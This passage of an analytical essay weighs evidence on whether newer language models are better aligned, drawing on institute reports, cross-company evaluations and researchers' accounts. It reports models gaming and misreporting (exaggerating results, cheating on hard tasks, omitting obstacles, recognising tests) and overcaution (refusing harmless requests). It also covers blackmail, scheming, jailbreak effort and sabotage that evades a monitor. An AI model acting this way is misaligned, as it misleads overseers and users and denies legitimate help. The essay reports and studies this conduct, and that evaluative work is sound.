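He also thinks alignment is improving too slowly for the rising stakes. The invented company's rate of unwanted behaviour falls from 10 to 8.2 per cent in three years. If use of its models doubles each year, the number of conversations with unwanted behaviour still rises about 6.6-fold over those three years.

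The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) plots models' scores on GPQA, a test of advanced science questions, against the average success rate of attacks from a public competition to break AI agents. The R² was 0.097, so capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in attack success rates. The institute concluded that more capable models do not necessarily have better safeguards.

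This is good evidence against the idea that safety comes automatically with capability, but it does not show that compute and recipes have no effect. Let u again be the effect of ten times the compute, and w the effect of a recipe ten times as efficient. If compute and recipe efficiency vary equally across the models, a regression on capability alone estimates the average of the two effects, (u + w)/2. If u is +0.5 and w is −0.5, the regression line is flat even though both affect safety.

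A weak correlation is also hard to measure precisely. An R² of 0.097 means a correlation of about 0.31 in size. With 20 models, the 95 per cent interval would run from about −0.15 to +0.66, which includes both no relationship and a fairly strong one.

The institute also compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to make the earlier one answer requests about biological misuse, using a publicly known weakness. The later one took over 7 hours and required a new attack. This roughly fortyfold increase in effort doesn't show that models in general improved that much in six months, because the institute found similarly large gaps among recent models. It says the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money developers put into them.

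Some of that effort goes into separate programs that monitor conversations and block harmful answers. The time needed to break a system therefore measures the safety of the whole product, which a developer could improve without changing the model.

The institute's best evidence that developers' effort matters comes from comparing different requests to a single model. Its experts took much longer to find an attack that worked for biological misuse than for other kinds of misuse. The model's compute, recipe and release date are the same for every request, so none of them can explain the gap by itself. Developers may have defended more heavily against biological misuse. Such misuse may also be easier to block because, as the institute points out, some dangerous requests have few legitimate uses.

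### Models released in the same week

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's models. Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, report Anthropic's results for four OpenAI models alongside Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In the main audits, the same AI agent questioned all six models and the same judge graded them, at about the same time.

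OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini two days later. On most tests, o3 did as well as Anthropic's best public models or better. GPT-4.1 often cooperated with clearly harmful requests, including help with planning terrorist attacks, when its instructions encouraged it to be permissive. Two days of general progress cannot explain this difference. GPT-4o, released eleven months before GPT-4.1, was similarly permissive. Among these models, the kind of training seems to have mattered more than the release date.

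The gap between o3 and GPT-4.1 combines the effect of the training recipe with the effect of any capability that came with it. OpenAI trained o3 to reason at length, which made it better at hard problems and may also have made it better at applying safety rules. The two models may also have used different amounts of compute. But o3 was not better at everything, since it refused harmless requests in about 4 per cent of conversations in an extreme set of scenarios, against less than 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

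Two explanations for o3's advantage are its training and the reasoning it writes before each answer. In its half of the exercise, OpenAI (2025) compared Claude models with written reasoning switched on and off, which leaves the weights unchanged. Claude models resisted attacks better without reasoning in one scenario, and Opus 4 also did better without it on tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims of its own. This makes it less likely that written reasoning alone explains o3's results, although o3 may use its reasoning differently.

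The exercise also includes two pairs of models. The models in each pair came out on the same day but differ in size. If both had the same training recipe, comparing them would estimate u. The table shows how the larger model in each pair did.

| Test | Opus 4, compared with Sonnet 4 | o3, compared with o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperation with misuse (Anthropic's test) | Worse | Better |
| Scheming (OpenAI's test) | Worse | Better |
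| Blackmail (Anthropic's test, modified for o3 and o4-mini) | No comparable figure | Worse (9% against 1%) |

The larger models behaved worse at Anthropic and mostly better at OpenAI. Compute could have opposite effects at the two companies, but the models in each pair more likely had different recipes. The name o4-mini suggests a later generation than o3. The summary of Anthropic's tests ranks the two together, but the detailed results group o4-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as worse on many measures, including misuse.

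In one test, Bowman and colleagues tried to adjust for capability. They asked each model to do an ordinary task and also carry out a harmful side task without a monitoring model noticing. A weak model may fail at both, so they divided the success rate on the side task by the rate on the main task. The Claude models were much more successful at the sabotage, but most of their lead came from being better at this kind of task in Anthropic's test software. After the adjustment, o3 was worse at hidden sabotage than expected and o4-mini was better. The adjustment assumes that skill at sabotage rises in proportion to general skill. The test also measures only a model's ability to evade oversight, not its inclination to do so.

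### A study that found some newer models worse

Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026), in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*, gave the same 726 hostile prompts to four models and later to a successor of each. Half the prompts were text only and half included an image. People rated each answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful). The percentages below come from the counts of ratings in the paper's appendix.

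| Older and newer model | Rated at least mildly harmful | Rated very or extremely harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19.2 → 26.6 | 9.4 → 5.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 10.7 → 19.1 | 3.2 → 4.4 |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62.4 → 54.9 | 37.6 → 29.2 |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 38.6 → 33.9 | 20.5 → 18.2 |

Ford and colleagues count any rating above 1 as a successful attack, and on that basis conclude that the GPT and Claude models became more vulnerable. The conclusion for GPT depends on the cut-off, because GPT-5 gave more mildly harmful answers than GPT-4o but fewer very harmful ones. A likely reason is that GPT-4o flatly refused in 63 per cent of the ratings and GPT-5 in only 0.4 per cent. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with safe completions, a method that teaches a model to give whatever help is safe instead of refusing outright, and partial answers give raters more to object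 to. The Claude result is better evidence that a newer model got worse, because the percentages of mildly harmful and very harmful answers both rose.

The paper's main text gives different figures for some of the older models, including less than 7 per cent for GPT-4o on both kinds of prompt, so the size of the changes is uncertain.

The prompts stayed the same, but seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones, apparently with nobody in both groups. A stricter second group would make all the newer models look worse. The researchers' statistical model includes a random effect for each rater, but random effects are assumed to average zero, so most of a general difference between the groups would show up as a difference between the AI models.

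Stricter raters cannot easily explain why the Pixtral and Qwen models improved. A change of raters that added the same number of points to every model would not affect comparisons between families. The GPT rate rose by 7.4 points and the Qwen rate fell by 4.7, a relative change of 12.1 points. But the raters disagreed most often about whether an answer was harmless or mildly harmful, which is where most of GPT-5's increase lies. Having the second group rate a sample of the older answers would have shown how much the change of raters mattered.

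The pairs also do not all compare models from different periods. Mistral released Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large about two months apart in 2024, and the second has about ten times as many parameters, so that row mainly compares sizes. Ford and colleagues say they could not attribute any of the differences to particular changes in architecture or training because they had access only to the finished models.

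### Harder tasks

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes the optimistic view of current models. He worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.5, which had done best in Leike's comparison of Claude models, and its successor Opus 4.6. He found that they often exaggerated what they had done, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and cheated on very difficult tasks without making this clear. He says Anthropic's published safety assessments had led him to expect much better behaviour.

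Greenblatt accepts that his use is unusual. He gives models long, difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and he suspects that misbehaviour is more common near the limit of a model's ability. If he is right, a comparison between generations depends on how many of the test's tasks are near each model's limit. Suppose a model misbehaves on 2 per cent of the tasks that it finds easy and 20 per cent of those near its limit. If half the tasks in a test are near an old model's limit, it misbehaves on 11 per cent of them overall. If only a tenth are near a newer model's limit, the newer model misbehaves on 3.8 per cent, even though it behaves no better than the old model on tasks that are equally hard for it.

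The newer model misbehaves less on the same tasks, and this improvement is part of the effect of capability. But people give harder tasks to more capable models. If they keep giving each generation tasks of the same relative difficulty, the rate of misbehaviour in use stays at 11 per cent.

Greenblatt gives about a 70 per cent chance that the problems he describes will be greatly reduced within a year, and about a 45 per cent chance that they will almost disappear. These forecasts are for tasks as difficult, relative to the models' ability, as the ones he gives them now. He also found Opus 4.6 much better than Opus 4.5 at finishing its work. So he disagrees with the optimists more about how well models behave now than about whether they are improving.

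His experience also raises doubts about automated audits. AI reviewers often accepted misleading accounts of a task, especially when he had not told them what kind of cheating to look for. Another model grades these audits, so a model that gets better at making its work look good might score higher without behaving better.

The newest comparison shows little improvement. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes the safety document that OpenAI published with those models in November 2026. The models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on their work. GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for helping AI to improve itself, so more capability in this area did not bring better scores on most tests. This is a single step between releases, and a change in training recipe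 could have offset a benefit from capability.

### Testing old models again

Running old models on the current test suite fixes the evaluation date, so changes to the tests cannot produce the trend. Anthropic did this in 2025 when it tested GPT-4o, which was then about a year old.

Comparing the new scores with the original ones also shows how much changes to the tests affected the trend. Suppose the invented company's published scores fell by 0.8 points a year, but scores from rerunning all its models on the current suite fall by 0.6. Changes to the tests then account for 0.2 points a year. The company still cannot tell how much of the remaining 0.6 came from compute and how much from recipes.

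Running the same test suite on every model may not give a fair comparison. In one test, OpenAI took prompts that its human testers had found by trying to break particular OpenAI models and ran them on other models, including Claude. OpenAI warns that this is not a like-for-like comparison. Suppose two models each fail on 5 per cent of all possible prompts, but on different ones. If a suite contained only prompts that broke the older model, the older model would fail all of them and the newer model almost none. Developers often build tests from past failures, so this bias will tend to favour newer models. Prompts found by attacking the newest model would have the opposite effect.

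Older models may also look safe because they cannot operate the tools in a modern test and so cannot misuse them. Anthropic's test software, which it had designed for Claude, caused GPT-4o and o3 to make clear errors with tools in about 6 per cent of conversations.

A newer model may recognise an old test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) explains that a setting that looked real to one generation may look artificial to the next. The quoted safety document also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra. Zvi argues that unchanged scores therefore mean OpenAI is losing ground. In the worst case, a model misbehaves only when it does not recognise the test. If the measured rate of misbehaviour then stays at 5 per cent from one model to the next while the share of tests recognised rises from 20 to 40 per cent, the rate in unrecognised settings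 has risen from 6.25 to 8.3 per cent.

OpenAI reports that models with better test scores also tended to behave better in production. That makes it more plausible that the tests measure something real about how models behave, but it doesn't show whether compute or the training recipe produced the improvement.

### Do developers need to know the cause?

Optimists can reply that developers do not need to separate the effects of capability, release date and training recipe. Forecasting the next on-trend model requires only their combined trend, which the data identify. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike argues that developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former safety researcher at Redwood Research, adds that because progress has been smooth, people can fail at alignment many times, learn from the mistakes and still be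 safe.

The argument that newer models are better aligned is strong as long as safety methods keep pace with capability. A company that tests each model before release can also notice when the trend changes.

The forecast may fail if capability grows faster than safety methods improve. Suppose AI systems take over much of the research, and the invented company's capability grows by 3.6 factors of ten a year instead of 1.2, while its safety training improves at the old pace. In story A, the score falls by 1.8 points a year, three times as fast as before. In story B, the extra capability adds 0.9 points a year and better safety training removes 0.9, so the improvement stops, and any faster growth would make each model worse than the last. Leike thinks that AI has begun to speed up its own development and that this could leave little time for alignment research.

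He and Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, also think the hardest problem will be overseeing systems that are smarter than people. Greenblatt expects many current methods to stop working at that point. If so, a trend among models whose work people can still check would be a poor guide to later models, even if capability kept growing at the same rate.

The table summarises what each comparison can estimate.

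| Evidence | What stayed the same | What changed | What it estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audits of Claude models, *Alignment is not solved* | Developer and type of test | Compute, recipe, release date | Total improvement along one company's trend |
| Training against ten failures, Chen and colleagues | Starting model | Post-training | Effect of post-training on those failures |
| Capability and alignment rise together, Windows on Theory | Nothing specified | Capability, compute, recipe, date | Direction of the overall trend, by one expert's judgement |
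| GPQA scores and attacks, UK AI Security Institute | Set of attacks | Capability, compute, recipe, developer | Link with capability, mixing compute and recipe |
| Two systems six months apart, UK AI Security Institute | Type of request | Model, safeguards, release date | Difference in safety between two products |
| Different requests to one model, UK AI Security Institute | Model and release date | Type of request | Effect of targeted defences, plus differences between types of request |
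| o3 and GPT-4.1, Bowman and colleagues | Developer, test date and, within two days, release date | Recipe, capability, possibly compute | Effect of the reasoning recipe, including any added capability |
| Four pairs of models, Ford and colleagues | Prompts, and developer within each pair | Compute, recipe, raters | Total change between models, plus any effect of new raters |
| Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on difficult work, Redwood Research | User and broad type of task | Model version | Behaviour near the limit of a model's ability, as one user saw it |
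| GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, Zvi | Developer and most tests | Capability, recipe, awareness of tests | One step along OpenAI's trend |
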